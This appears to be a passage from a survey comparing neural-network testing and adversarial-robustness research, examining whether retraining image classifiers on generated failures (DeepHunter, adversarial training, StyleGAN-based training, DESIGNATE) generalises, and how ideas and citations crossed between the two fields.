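A developer who retrains a network on artificial fog hopes it will also handle rain better, or at least real fog. Most retraining experiments don't measure this, because their test images come from the same tool and settings as the training images. RobOT, for example, tests its retrained networks on FGSM and PGD attacks at the same strengths used in retraining.

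### Four tests of how far a repair reaches

The tests below run roughly from the easiest to the hardest:

- **New seeds.** The tester applies the same kind of change, at the same strength, to pictures that played no part in retraining.
- **Greater strength.** She makes the same change larger, for example rotating pictures by 45 degrees after training on rotations of up to 30.
- **A different change.** She tries blur after training on rotations.
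- **Naturally collected data.** She uses photographs that nobody has altered. Photographs held out from the original dataset are easier than photographs from another source.

In all but the last test, she has to run the search again on the retrained network.

The linear classifier from the adversarial training example can pass one of these tests and fail the others. Its margin is $x_1 + x_2$, and training has protected the seed (1, 1) against changes of up to 0.8 in each number. Assume the correct label stays the same throughout the table.

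| Test | Input | Permitted change | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training condition | (1, 1) | Up to 0.8 in each number | 0.4 |
| New seed | (1.2, 0.9) | Up to 0.8 in each number | 0.5 |
| Greater strength | (1, 1) | Up to 1.2 in each number | −0.4 |
| Different change | (1, 1) | Up to 2.5 in one number only | −0.5 |
| Natural data | (0.3, −0.5) | None | −0.2 |

The tests are ordered by how little the training data reveals about each one, so accuracy does not necessarily fall from one test to the next. Most natural photographs are easy to classify, and a network can get nearly all of them right while failing under every new attack.

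### Training on attacks did not repair DeepHunter's failures

Yang and colleagues tested whether repairing a network with one field's methods also helps against the other field's methods. They replicated the study by Yan and colleagues on 13 combinations of network and data, using MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs with higher resolution than the other three. FGSM and PGD could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on MNIST, 8/255 on SVHN, and 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and EuroSAT.

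DeepHunter, the coverage-guided fuzzer, has nine image transformations. Yang and colleagues also built two restricted versions of it, one limited to the four transformations they call differentiable (adjusting contrast, adjusting brightness, changing some pixel values and adding noise) and the other to the five they call non-differentiable (shifting, scaling, shearing, rotating and blurring).

To repair the networks, they either added all of DeepHunter's generated pictures to the training set or used a standard software library for adversarial training with FGSM or PGD. They then compared groups of results with significance tests, in which a small p-value means that a difference this large would be unlikely if the groups didn't really differ.

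| Comparison | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification under FGSM and PGD, against DeepHunter | Higher under the attacks | Below 0.001 |
| Misclassification under the two restricted versions of DeepHunter | No significant difference | 0.45 |
| Accuracy on unaltered pictures after any of the repairs | Lower than before | 0.002 |
| Accuracy on DeepHunter's pictures after training on FGSM or PGD | Lower than before | 0.024 |
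| Accuracy on the two restricted versions' pictures after that training | No advantage for differentiable changes | Not given |

Adversarial training made the networks worse on DeepHunter's pictures, though the p-value doesn't show by how much. Yang and colleagues report that retraining on DeepHunter's pictures didn't fix the failures that FGSM and PGD found, either.

In one part of the experiment, Yang and colleagues retrained networks on misclassified pictures that raised coverage, and separately on ones that didn't. They updated the network after each batch and used the updated version to find the next, which is closer to how developers work than retraining on one large batch. None of 11 measures of network quality differed significantly between the two groups, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. These results give developers no reason to prefer the pictures that raised coverage, though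 they don't prove that the two groups were equally useful.

### Do the two methods find different defects?

Yang and colleagues conclude that coverage-guided and gradient-based methods find different defects "even using the same image transformations". If so, testing research would have found failures that attacks can't reach, and those failures would have to be repaired separately. The experiment is consistent with this interpretation, but also with two simpler ones.

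The methods didn't use the same transformations. A brightness change is differentiable, but it can easily exceed the norm bound. If DeepHunter brightens a CIFAR-10 picture by 40 of the 255 brightness levels, the result is further from its seed than any picture used in adversarial training, because the attacks could change each pixel by at most 16 levels. Contrast changes can also exceed the limit. Multiplying every pixel by 1.3 moves a pixel from 150 to 195, nearly three times the allowed change. Restricting DeepHunter to differentiable changes therefore removes rotation and blur, but its pictures can still fall outside the range allowed to the attacks.

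The two restricted versions of DeepHunter separate changes to pixel values from changes that move pixels or mix them with their neighbours. The word "differentiable" doesn't capture this distinction, because gradients can also be computed through blur and rotation. Engstrom and colleagues used gradient attacks to search over rotations.

One could test this explanation by modifying DeepHunter to clip each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its seed value after every brightness or contrast change. If adversarial training then repaired the failures, the original result came from the difference between the sets of changes that the attacks and DeepHunter allow. Separate results for each dataset would also help, because training should carry over better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. The MNIST attacks could change a pixel by 76 brightness levels, which is enough to cover a uniform shift of 40.

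The other explanation is that the network lost accuracy on unaltered pictures. A network that gets worse at these will usually do worse on altered ones too, even if it has become less sensitive to the alterations. For example, accuracy might fall from 92% to 84% on unaltered pictures and from 70% to 65% on DeepHunter's. If every picture that fails unaltered also fails after DeepHunter changes it, the share of correctly classified seeds that DeepHunter breaks falls from about 24% to 23%. The repair would have helped very slightly, even though accuracy on DeepHunter's pictures fell. Yang and colleagues found significant drops on both kinds of picture, so they would need success rates per seed to separate these effects.

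The comparison between the two restricted versions can't show whether adversarial training repaired differentiable failures either. It shows only whether accuracy after training was higher on differentiable changes than on the others, and one kind of change may have been harder from the start. Yang and colleagues would have to compare accuracy on the differentiable failures before and after training.

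Their practical advice still holds despite these objections. A developer who has trained a network against PGD shouldn't assume that it can handle the images DeepHunter generates. But the result is weaker support for the claim that a coverage-guided search exposes a separate class of defects, because an attacker who could make the same large brightness changes might find the same failures.

### Robustness researchers found the same limit

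Robustness researchers had already found that adversarial training often protects only against the attack used in training. In an early example, an MNIST network trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes did worse on rotated digits than an ordinary network. *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) compared more kinds of change, using networks trained to recognise ten types of scene in LSUN, a large set of photographs.

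Each row in the table is a network trained against one kind of change, and each column gives its accuracy under a different attack. The spatial attack shifts parts of the picture, and the recolouring attack changes its colours. The perceptual attack limits how different the changed picture is estimated to look from the original. The generative attack uses a GAN to change the picture.

| Trained against | Unaltered | PGD | Spatial | Recolouring | Perceptual | Generative |
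|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 81.2% | 56.7% | 5.1% | 37.9% | 2.8% | 6.3% |
| AdvProp | 89.4% | 57.6% | 6.0% | 38.5% | 3.5% | 7.8% |
| Spatial | 76.3% | 3.1% | 66.0% | 4.1% | 2.2% | 5.4% |
| Recolouring | 88.6% | 7.3% | 0.4% | 60.7% | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| Perceptual | 72.4% | 40.1% | 46.3% | 42.5% | 30.1% | 18.3% |
| Generative | 89.5% | 39.4% | 47.8% | 52.3% | 28.9% | 78.4% |

AdvProp is a form of adversarial training that normalises clean and altered images separately, which avoids most of the usual loss of accuracy on clean images. The robustness it produces doesn't carry over to other attacks any better than the robustness from ordinary PGD training.

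Three networks were each trained against one of PGD, spatial changes or recolouring, then tested on the other two. Accuracy was below 10% in five of the six tests. The exception was the network trained against PGD, which had 37.9% accuracy under recolouring, but the network trained against recolouring had only 7.3% under PGD.

Allowed sets may explain this difference. A mild recolouring moves each pixel by a limited amount, so it probably lies within the norm bound or close to it. Most norm-bounded changes aren't recolourings, however, because they alter neighbouring pixels of the same colour in different ways. Training on norm-bounded changes therefore covers much of the set of mild recolourings, while training on recolourings leaves most norm-bounded changes uncovered. Adversarial training seems to have helped here with small colour changes, which are similar to DeepHunter's brightness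 and contrast changes. This supports the explanation that attributes DeepHunter's failures to allowed sets.

The table has no row for an ordinary network, so it doesn't show exactly how much each kind of training improved results against the other attacks. A score of 4% under recolouring might be an improvement if the ordinary network scored zero. But the differences between rows are large enough to show that a network protected against one change usually isn't similarly protected against another.

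Even a proven guarantee of robustness applies only to the kinds of changes it was proved for. Poursaeed and colleagues tested a classifier protected by randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to pictures and comes with a guarantee for small $\ell_2$ changes. Its accuracy fell from 63.1% on unaltered pictures to 37.8% when a GAN altered fine details and 21.7% when the GAN altered larger features. These results don't contradict the guarantee, because it doesn't cover such changes.

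### Training on pictures from a generative model

The last two rows of the table show that some kinds of training do carry over. The generative row is the method that Poursaeed and colleagues propose. They use StyleGAN, a GAN with two sets of adjustable numbers. The style variables $y$ control things such as the camera's viewpoint, the choice of furniture in a bedroom, and colours. The noise variables $\eta$ control fine details. Write $g(y, \eta)$ for the picture that the GAN draws, $F$ for the classifier and $J$ for its loss. To alter the style, the program picks the label $l$ that the classifier considers least likely for the picture and repeats the step

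$$y \leftarrow y - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_y J(F(g(y, \eta)),\, l)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. This is FGSM aimed at a chosen wrong label, except that it changes the GAN's style instead of the pixels. A similar step changes the noise variables.

Training uses equal numbers of clean and altered pictures, and the program makes new altered ones as the network changes. It alters different groups of the GAN's layers in turn, so some pictures differ in composition and others only in detail. To keep the pictures realistic, it discards any that take more than ten steps to fool the classifier.

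Poursaeed and colleagues report each network's average accuracy on attacks it didn't train against. Their method scores 42.1%, compared with 36.5% for perceptual training, the best alternative. These averages cover different attacks, because the one for perceptual training includes the generative attack, which only their network had trained on. On PGD, spatial changes and recolouring, which neither network had trained on, their method averages 46.5% and perceptual training averages 43.0%.

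Much of the generative network's remaining lead comes from its higher accuracy on ordinary pictures. Of the pictures it gets right unaltered, it still gets roughly 52% right under attack (46.5 divided by 89.5), compared with 59% for the perceptual network. A developer would probably still prefer the generative network, because it gives more correct answers both with and without an attack. But the figures don't show that generative training makes a network less sensitive to unfamiliar changes than perceptual training does.

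For natural data, Poursaeed and colleagues trained a network on LSUN to tell cars from cats and tested it on ImageNet photographs. They grouped ImageNet's many car and cat classes into those two categories.

| Training | LSUN | ImageNet | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% | 91.4% | 2.8 points |
| Generative adversarial | 94.7% | 92.0% | 2.7 points |

Accuracy rose by 0.6 points on ImageNet and by almost as much on LSUN, so the loss from moving to a new source changed by only 0.1 points. Without error bars, that change cannot be distinguished from noise, and even the 0.6-point gain might not recur if the network were trained again.

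The method also slightly raised accuracy on unaltered test data in other tasks: from 88.9% to 89.5% for LSUN scenes, from 95.7% to 96.2% for a task on faces, and from 96.1% to 96.5% on CIFAR-10. These consistent gains are encouraging because adversarial training with norm-bounded changes usually lowers accuracy on unaltered data. Poursaeed and colleagues attribute the gains to the GAN, which keeps the altered pictures close to real ones.

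Testing that explanation requires a control in which the network trains on the same number of StyleGAN pictures without any adversarial change, because generated pictures might help simply as extra data. Generated failures don't always help. When Poursaeed and colleagues trained on failures from an earlier generative method, accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by 1.1 to 1.4 points on three datasets. That method used a different GAN, so comparing the two methods can't separate the effect of the search from the quality of the pictures.

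### Turning three-dimensional objects

A renderer gives a tester more direct control over a scene than a GAN does. Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*, used one that computes how each pixel changes when someone turns an object, moves points on its surface or changes the lighting. Write $\theta$ for these scene settings and $R(\theta)$ for the rendered picture. The chain rule then gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the scene:

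$$\nabla_\theta L = \Big(\frac{\partial R}{\partial \theta}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_x L, \qquad x = R(\theta)$$

The last factor is the gradient that FGSM uses, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel. Differentiating through the renderer converts this into a direction in which to change the scene, such as which way to turn an object, so any gradient attack can search over scenes. Jain and colleagues adapted iterated FGSM, plain gradient steps with a PGD-style limit, and C&W, and they call the resulting failures semantic counterexamples.

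The pictures showed 3D computer models of objects in 12 classes, including aeroplanes, buses and helmets. Turning the objects caused most of the loss in accuracy. With C&W, turning alone reduced the accuracy of VGG-16 to 54.3%, moving surface points alone reduced it to 89.2%, and changing the lighting had no effect. The attacks in the next table changed both pose and surface points. People recognised the objects in 98% of cases, so most of the failures were real errors by the networks.

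To repair the networks, Jain and colleagues replaced half of the training pictures with counterexamples and trained for another 20 epochs. They evaluated the retrained networks both on test pictures altered to fool the original networks and on pictures newly altered to fool the retrained ones.

| Network | Attack in training and testing | Before retraining | After, old altered pictures | After, fresh attack |
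|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Repeated FGSM | 52.9% | 93.6% | 79.7% |
| VGG-16 | Gradient steps | 65.7% | 94.6% | 91.0% |
| VGG-16 | C&W | 48.5% | 95.0% | 87.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Repeated FGSM | 46.9% | 94.6% | 50.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Gradient steps | 61.2% | 94.7% | 56.9% |
| ResNet-50 | C&W | 69.8% | 95.5% | 71.1% |

Every repaired network scores very well on the old altered pictures. Under new attacks, VGG-16 still shows a large gain, but ResNet-50 shows almost none. ResNet-50's accuracy is about 95% on the old pictures and between 50% and 71% under the new attacks, so testing only on the old pictures would have greatly overstated its improvement. The new attacks used a smaller set of 232 test pictures, which makes differences of a few points unreliable but can't account for a drop from 94.6% to 50.0%.

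Jain and colleagues present the ResNet-50 results as a success because they compare them with a different starting point from the one in the table above. Their row of starting values is identical to the one for VGG-16 to three decimal places, so it is probably a copying error. The table above uses the starting values from their other ResNet-50 experiments.

ResNet-50 may have been harder to repair than VGG-16 because its rotations could be larger. The search with gradient steps could change the pose by up to 3 radians (172 degrees) for ResNet-50, compared with 1 radian (57 degrees) for VGG-16. A fixed batch can cover a modest range of viewpoints much more easily than almost every viewpoint.

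Retraining VGG-16 against one attack also improved its accuracy against the other two, from a range of 48.3% to 68.5% before retraining to a range of 79.7% to 91.8% after. Jain and colleagues take this as evidence that robustness carries over between methods. But all three methods search largely the same space, because they rotate the same objects and move the same surface points. The result is therefore closer to a test on new seeds than to a test on different kinds of change. The study also used no photographs, so it doesn't show whether a network that recognises a rendered bus from more angles would do better on a real one.

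The study also lacks the most useful control, retraining on randomly turned objects. Jain and colleagues did use random and evenly spread samples to look for failures. Five evenly spread samples per object reduced VGG-16's accuracy to 27.4%, whereas the best gradient attack reduced it only to 48.5%. Jain and colleagues object that sampling is inefficient because it needs five attempts to find one useful picture, but the gradient attacks also ran for five steps, and each step has to render the object and compute a gradient. As in Engstrom and colleagues' rotation experiments, sampling worked well because the main change has only a few dimensions. Random rotations during training might have produced the same improvement without any attack.

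### Simulated streets and real photographs

The best evidence of gains on real photographs comes from software testing. Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024), in *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, tested networks that label every pixel of a picture, for example as road, building or car. Their tool, DESIGNATE, works in a loop:

1. A genetic algorithm chooses the position and orientation of a camera car in a simulated town.
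2. The simulator produces a map with the correct label for each pixel.
3. A GAN turns the map into a realistic street scene.
4. The network under test labels the scene, and the tool compares its answer with the map.
5. The search keeps scenes that the network labels badly and that differ from those already found.

The tool measures difference using features from a separate network trained on ImageNet rather than the neurons of the network under test. It also filters out irrelevant scenes, such as those without cars.

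Accuracy on cars is the overlap between the pixels that the network labels as car and the pixels that really show one:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of car pixels the network labels as car, $FP$ the number of other pixels it labels as car, and $FN$ the number of car pixels it misses. If a car covers 1,000 pixels and the network labels 900 of them as car, along with 100 pixels of road, the overlap is 900/1,100, or 0.82.

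Attaoui and colleagues retrained a network for street scenes for 100 epochs on its 2,975 original photographs plus the generated scenes. They then tested it on 500 real photographs from Cityscapes, the dataset it was built for. They also retrained a network that labels rocks and sand on Mars in the same way, tested it on 966 real pictures, and scored it by the average overlap across all classes. Every figure comes from ten repetitions.

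| Added to the training data | Streets: median | Streets: average | Mars: median | Mars: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, no retraining | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Nothing, extra epochs only | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Random scenes drawn by the GAN | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| DESIGNATE without the GAN | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| DESIGNATE without the search for variety | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
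| DeepJanus | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| DESIGNATE | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

This experiment has controls that most retraining studies lack. For streets, extra epochs account for two points of DESIGNATE's eight-point gain in the median, random scenes account for one more, and choosing the scenes accounts for the remaining five. DESIGNATE was also at a slight disadvantage, since its search kept about 721 scenes per run, while the random version could add up to 900.

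Removing the GAN lowered the street median by four points and brought the Mars average below that of the original network. The Mars simulator was crude, so the network probably learned things from its unconverted pictures that don't hold in real ones. Removing the search for variety also lowered the street result by four points, even though that version found scenes on which the original network did worse. More varied failures were thus more useful than harder ones. This gives some support to testing researchers' emphasis on diversity, although the measure that helped is unrelated to coverage.

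The improvement was largest on the street photographs with the lowest scores. The original network scored 0.00 at the fifth percentile, meaning that in at least 5% of the photographs its car labels barely overlapped the cars. The network retrained with DESIGNATE scored 0.34 at that percentile, while every other version stayed at zero.

The Mars result is weaker. DESIGNATE's average was only one point above DeepJanus's and two above that of random scenes. A randomly chosen DESIGNATE result is better than a randomly chosen DeepJanus result about 55% of the time, and Attaoui and colleagues treat anything below 56% as no practical difference. The network also became worse on the pictures it had handled best, as the upper quartile fell from 0.77 to 0.69. Training for extra epochs without the generated scenes lowered it further, to 0.63, so the scenes didn't cause the drop.

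Retraining with TACTIC, an earlier tool that changes the weather in existing photographs, gave a median of 0.84 on streets, no better than training for extra epochs. TACTIC should have had an advantage, because Attaoui and colleagues applied it to 220 photographs from the validation set and then tested on that set. But in two of its five weather conditions, the altered photographs no longer showed any cars, which made their labels wrong, so the comparison is a poor test of whether training on different weather helps.

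DESIGNATE's GAN was trained on Cityscapes, the same dataset used to train the network and supply the test photographs. The generated scenes therefore resemble the test photographs in camera, city and light. If the GAN's training data included any validation photographs, the scenes could even reproduce some of their details. Testing on photographs from another dataset would show whether the network's improvement in finding cars extends beyond Cityscapes. Attaoui and colleagues also didn't compare DESIGNATE with ordinary augmentation or adversarial training, so a method that needs less compute might match it.

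### What separates the gains that carried over

The next table sorts the results by test. "Not tested" means that the study reports no such result.

| Study | New seeds | Greater strength | Different change | Natural data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, training on FGSM or PGD | No result reported | Not tested | Worse on DeepHunter's pictures | Worse on the original test sets |
| Jain and colleagues | Large gain on VGG-16, little on ResNet-50 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
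| Poursaeed and colleagues | From 0% to 78.4% | Not tested | 28.9% to 52.3%, no ordinary network for comparison | 0.6 points on a new source |
| Attaoui and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 8 points in the street median, same source |

The variety of the training pictures seems to matter more than their difficulty. Networks trained on one narrow kind of change mostly failed on others, while the generative and perceptual networks, which were trained on many kinds, kept some accuracy on all of them. The DESIGNATE results also suggest this, because the version that searched only for hard scenes produced worse failures but a smaller improvement. A study could confirm this by varying only the mix of changes while keeping the generator and the number of pictures constant.

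The pictures used for retraining also need to resemble those in the final test. Both successful results on natural data relied on a GAN trained on the same dataset as the classifier, and the Mars network got worse on average when Attaoui and colleagues left the GAN out. Retraining with such a GAN helps a developer whose product will process pictures like those she already has, but it helps much less if she expects unfamiliar conditions such as fog, because a GAN trained on clear-weather photographs has had no examples of them.

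Generating new failures during training seems less important for handling natural photographs than for resisting attacks. DESIGNATE improved a network with one fixed batch, whereas ResNet-50 remained vulnerable to new searches for failures after training on fixed batches. An attacker can adapt to the repaired network, while what appears on a street doesn't depend on the network. Testing researchers can therefore reasonably use slow simulators and a single round of retraining if they measure success on real pictures and don't claim that the network withstands attacks.

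The easiest missing test to add is a stronger version of the same change. A tester who has retrained a network on rotations of up to 30 degrees can measure its accuracy at 35, 40 and 45 degrees with the same tool and seeds. A gradual decline in accuracy would suggest that the network has learned something about rotation in general, while a sudden drop just past 30 degrees would suggest that it has learned only the range used in retraining.

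## Who cites whom, and which ideas crossed late

Testing researchers have cited work on adversarial examples since their first papers in 2017, and they soon used adversarial attacks in their experiments. They were much slower to adopt what robustness researchers had learned about checking whether a repair works. Testing researchers were slightly ahead of robustness researchers in studying realistic changes such as rain and rotation.

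### How researchers describe the division

Marijan and Gotlieb (2022), in *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, write that "two distinct communities" study the testing of machine learning. Machine learning researchers test a model while they build it, to estimate and improve its accuracy. Software testers examine more qualities, such as reliability and efficiency, and often test the model together with the rest of the system. Neither description mentions attacks, so their division doesn't quite match the one between testing and robustness research.

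Marijan and Gotlieb cover adversarial examples separately, as one of six challenges for testers. They say the typical way to make a network more robust is to find adversarial examples, add them to the training data and train another network, which is retraining rather than adversarial training.

In their 2019 survey of machine learning testing, Zhang and colleagues call adversarial example generation a separate literature that "deserves a survey of its own" and don't try to cover it fully. They also distinguish natural test inputs, which could occur in practice, from adversarial ones, which may not, but they apply the distinction inconsistently. They present DeepXplore and DeepTest as generators of natural inputs, then cite both as examples of adversarial input generation for self-driving cars.

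Zhang and colleagues were surprised that 38.2% of the 144 papers in their survey appeared at software engineering venues and only 19.4% at artificial intelligence venues. This is probably partly because they left out most work on adversarial examples, much of which appears at artificial intelligence venues. The later audit by Ghamizi and colleagues, with 68 software engineering papers and 13 machine learning papers, has a similar problem because they searched for words such as "testing" and "fuzzing". Because of how the papers were selected, neither collection can show how separate the fields are.

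### What three early testing papers cite

Nobody seems to have published a citation analysis of the two fields. The table gives a hand count of the references in three early testing papers to work on attacks that alter a classifier's input and on defences against them. Some references are hard to classify, so the figures could be off by two or three.

| Paper | Works on attacks and defences | How the paper uses them |
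|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore, 2017 | 19 of 90 references | Compares its inputs with adversarial examples, for coverage and for retraining |
| DeepTest, 2017 | 32 of 87 references | Mentions them but runs no attack |
| DeepGauge, by Ma and colleagues, 2018 | 17 in the section on attacks and defences | Runs four attacks to produce test data |

These testers clearly knew the attack literature. Ma and colleagues used attacks to produce inputs with known failures, then checked whether coverage measures changed when those inputs were added. Adding the attacked pictures barely changed neuron coverage at any of the four thresholds they tried, but it generally raised their own finer measures.

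Researchers can cite a paper without taking in its findings. DeepTest's discussion of related work lists *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* among the defences, although that paper introduced attacks and used them to defeat defensive distillation, a defence that appears in the same list.

Ma and colleagues made a similar mistake. They call a defence that transforms the input images "very effective", and in the next sentence refer readers to Athalye and colleagues, who had broken that defence, for a fuller discussion of defences.

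DLFuzz borrows more from attacks than any of the three papers in the table, yet its developers never compared it with one. Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *DLFuzz*, change a picture by following the gradient of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i - c + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{m} n_j$$

Here $c$ is the network's confidence in the label it gave the seed, the $c_i$ are its confidences in the $k$ next most likely labels, and the $n_j$ are the outputs of $m$ neurons that the tool tries to activate. Without the last term, this is an ordinary untargeted attack. Guo and colleagues credit the idea of optimising the input to earlier attack papers, limit the $\ell_2$ distance from the seed, and call the results adversarial inputs.

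The DLFuzz paper compares its method only with DeepXplore. It acknowledges that gradient attacks are efficient but objects, citing DeepXplore, that they have low neuron coverage. It doesn't compare DLFuzz with the same search without the coverage term, a comparison that Harel-Canada and colleagues made for other attacks two years later.

The raw counts also exaggerate DLFuzz's lead over DeepXplore. Guo and colleagues used 20 seeds per network. On one digit network, DeepXplore returned 20 failures and DLFuzz returned 47, which they report as 135% more. DeepXplore stops after one failure per seed, so it presumably succeeded on all 20 seeds, and DLFuzz couldn't have succeeded on more. DLFuzz's real advantage was its much smaller changes, which averaged a distance of 0.28 from the seed, compared with 8.26 for DeepXplore. An attack designed to find small changes would have been a more demanding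 comparison.

Software engineers continued to cite attack papers. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020), a report on research directions, cites the paper that introduced FGSM alongside work on code search and verifying networks.

The count covers only three papers, all from the testing side and all from 2017 or 2018, so it can't show how often robustness researchers cite testers. The papers by Mądry and colleagues and by Engstrom and colleagues came out in the same year as DeepXplore, so a missing citation in either would mean little. Papers from 2019 onwards, such as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* and those on AutoAttack and RobustBench, would be a fairer sample for counting those citations.

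One passage suggests that robustness researchers didn't think of testing as part of their field. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues wrote that changes that preserve a picture's content were largely unexplored in the robustness literature. DeepTest had applied blur, fog and rain to road images the year before. This may well be true of the robustness literature, but a reader would not learn from the passage that testers had already tried such changes.

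### People who worked in both fields

Goodfellow is the clearest example of a researcher who worked on both attacks and testing. In June 2017, he and Nicolas Papernot, who is also known for work on attacks, published "The Challenge of Verification and Testing of Machine Learning". DeepXplore, DeepTest and DeepGauge all cite it to support the claim that testing a network without looking inside it can miss rare failures. In 2018, Goodfellow co-wrote TensorFuzz with Odena and was also a coauthor of the paper by Gilmer and colleagues.

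Security researchers also helped create the early test generators. Suman Jana, who co-wrote DeepXplore and DeepTest, had co-written a 2014 security conference paper on finding errors in how programs check the certificates that identify websites. That paper used differential testing, which DeepXplore later applied to neural networks, and its title contained the phrase "adversarial testing". Minhui Xue and Bo Li, who co-wrote DeepGauge, had worked on attacks against malware detectors.

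Xiaowei Huang's work covers testing, attacks and verification. DeepXplore and DeepTest both cite a 2017 paper he co-wrote on verifying networks. In 2018 he co-wrote *Testing Deep Neural Networks* and *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, which discusses all three subjects. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a survey of security in which testing is one technique among several.

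Huang also worked with Matthew Wicker and Marta Kwiatkowska to turn the search for a picture that makes the network fail into a two-player game. The first player changes features of the picture to get as close as possible to an adversarial example, while the second may help, obstruct or move at random. Zhang and colleagues list this method under test generation, but Marijan and Gotlieb list it under adversarial example generation. Both descriptions are accurate, so a count of citations between the fields would depend on which field such papers were assigned to.

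### When three ideas crossed

The table gives the earliest dates among the best-known papers for three ideas. A less well-known paper could move any of them.

| Idea | Robustness research | Testing research | Probable connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong attacks to check a defence or repair | 2016, with a standard set of attacks in 2020 | 2023 | Testers borrowed it |
| Natural transformations of pictures | December 2017 | Earlier in 2017 | Separate origins, with borrowing later |
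| Human checks of generated failures | 2018, by outside assessors | 2017, by the developers, and 2022, by outside assessors | Unclear |

In 2016, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reported strong attacks that found an adversarial example for every picture tested on networks protected by defensive distillation. Athalye and colleagues examined a group of defences in 2018, and AutoAttack provided a standard evaluation in 2020.

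Testers soon used strong attacks to generate test inputs. Ma and colleagues did so in 2018 with C&W, which came from the 2016 paper, and Harel-Canada and colleagues added a coverage term to PGD in 2020. But when testers repaired a network, they seldom checked the result with the strongest attacks available. Ghamizi and colleagues audited 30 papers and found no such check in any of them.

In a 2023 paper, Ghamizi and colleagues recommend AutoAttack and RobustBench, and advise developers of test generators to compare their tools with the strongest attacks, including black-box ones. They clearly borrowed from robustness research, because they name a 2019 guide to evaluating robustness by Carlini and colleagues as one of three papers that inspired their work. Their recommendation came three years after AutoAttack and five years after the attacks on obfuscated gradients.

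The delay was smaller than it looks, since 21 of the 30 papers didn't retrain a network and so had no repair to check. Ghamizi and colleagues also excuse six papers from testing on robust networks, because none were publicly available when those papers appeared. They attribute the remaining problems partly to software engineers' much shorter experience with machine learning. That explanation is plausible for the first few years, but less so for papers from 2021 and 2022, when attacks, robust networks and instructions for using them were already public.

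**Natural transformations.** Testers had the idea of checking machine learning programs by changing their data before anyone used the term "adversarial example". Zhang and colleagues trace it to 2008, when Murphy and colleagues proposed six kinds of change, including adding a constant to every value and reordering the data. This early work used metamorphic relations to look for bugs in the learning program's code rather than for pictures that a correctly programmed network gets wrong.

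DeepTest rotated and shifted road images in 2017, before Engstrom and colleagues published their work on rotations and shifts that December, so the idea can't have come from that paper. Its references also suggest a separate origin, since they include the manual of a general image-processing library and two Photoshop tutorials, one on adding rain to a photograph and one on adding mist. The dates don't show whether Engstrom and colleagues knew about DeepTest.

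Later borrowing is easier to establish. In 2020, Zhong and colleagues took their limits on rotations and shifts from Engstrom and colleagues. Ghamizi and colleagues tested their repaired networks on pictures with altered brightness and similar damage from Hendrycks and Dietterich's 2019 benchmark. Testers had worked on such changes first, but by 2023 they were using a standard test set from machine learning research.

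**Human checks.** Both fields began to check their generated pictures at about the same time, but in different ways. DeepTest's developers reviewed the 6,339 errors that their tool reported for three steering networks and judged 130 of them, about 2%, to be false alarms. The share varied with the kind of change:

| Change | Reported errors | False alarms | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single transformations, such as blur or rotation | 330 | 27 | 8.2% |
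| Combinations chosen to raise coverage | 820 | 46 | 5.6% |
| Rain | 741 | 23 | 3.1% |
| Fog | 4,448 | 34 | 0.8% |

The overall figure of 2% mostly reflects the fog images, which make up 70% of the total. DeepTest's developers had also filtered out the single transformations likely to change the correct steering angle, so the first row would probably have been worse without the filter.

In 2018, Guo and colleagues checked all 366 pictures that their tool, DLFuzz, had generated and found none whose content had changed. Riccio and Tonella's assessors later got similar results for the two datasets Guo's team had used, so the original check was probably accurate. The assessors' results differed for a dataset of house numbers, which Guo's team had not used.

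Developers who check their own images know which label they intended, so they may recognise a damaged digit that a stranger couldn't read. It isn't clear whether Riccio and Tonella took the idea of using outside assessors from robustness research. Crowdsourcing is a common way to label images, so each field could easily have adopted it independently.

### Testing language models

Both fields worked on text before large language models became common. Zhang and colleagues describe a method for testing translation software that replaces a word with a similar one and checks that the translation stays consistent. Manual inspection found 99% of the generated sentence pairs suitable for this. Marijan and Gotlieb cite an attack on reading comprehension that inserted extra sentences into passages and reduced a system's score from 75% to 36%. Both methods change a text in a way that should leave the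 answer essentially the same, but testers called this a metamorphic relation and attackers called it an adversarial example.

The two fields still seem to use separate vocabularies, though nobody appears to have counted citations for the newer work either. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs*, a 2025 paper on language models, still describes the problem in terms of an attacker's knowledge and computing effort. Companies that build language models usually call the search for harmful answers red teaming, a term from security. The 2025 comparison of four test generators, by contrast, covered only image classifiers.

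The technical reasons for separating the fields are weaker for language models. Small pixel changes usually don't change an image's label, so robustness researchers could mostly avoid the oracle problem. In text, changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and an open question may have many acceptable answers. An attacker who gets an unusual answer therefore has to decide whether it counts as a failure, as testers have always had to do. Testers also need a threat model to claim that a language model withstands deliberate misuse.
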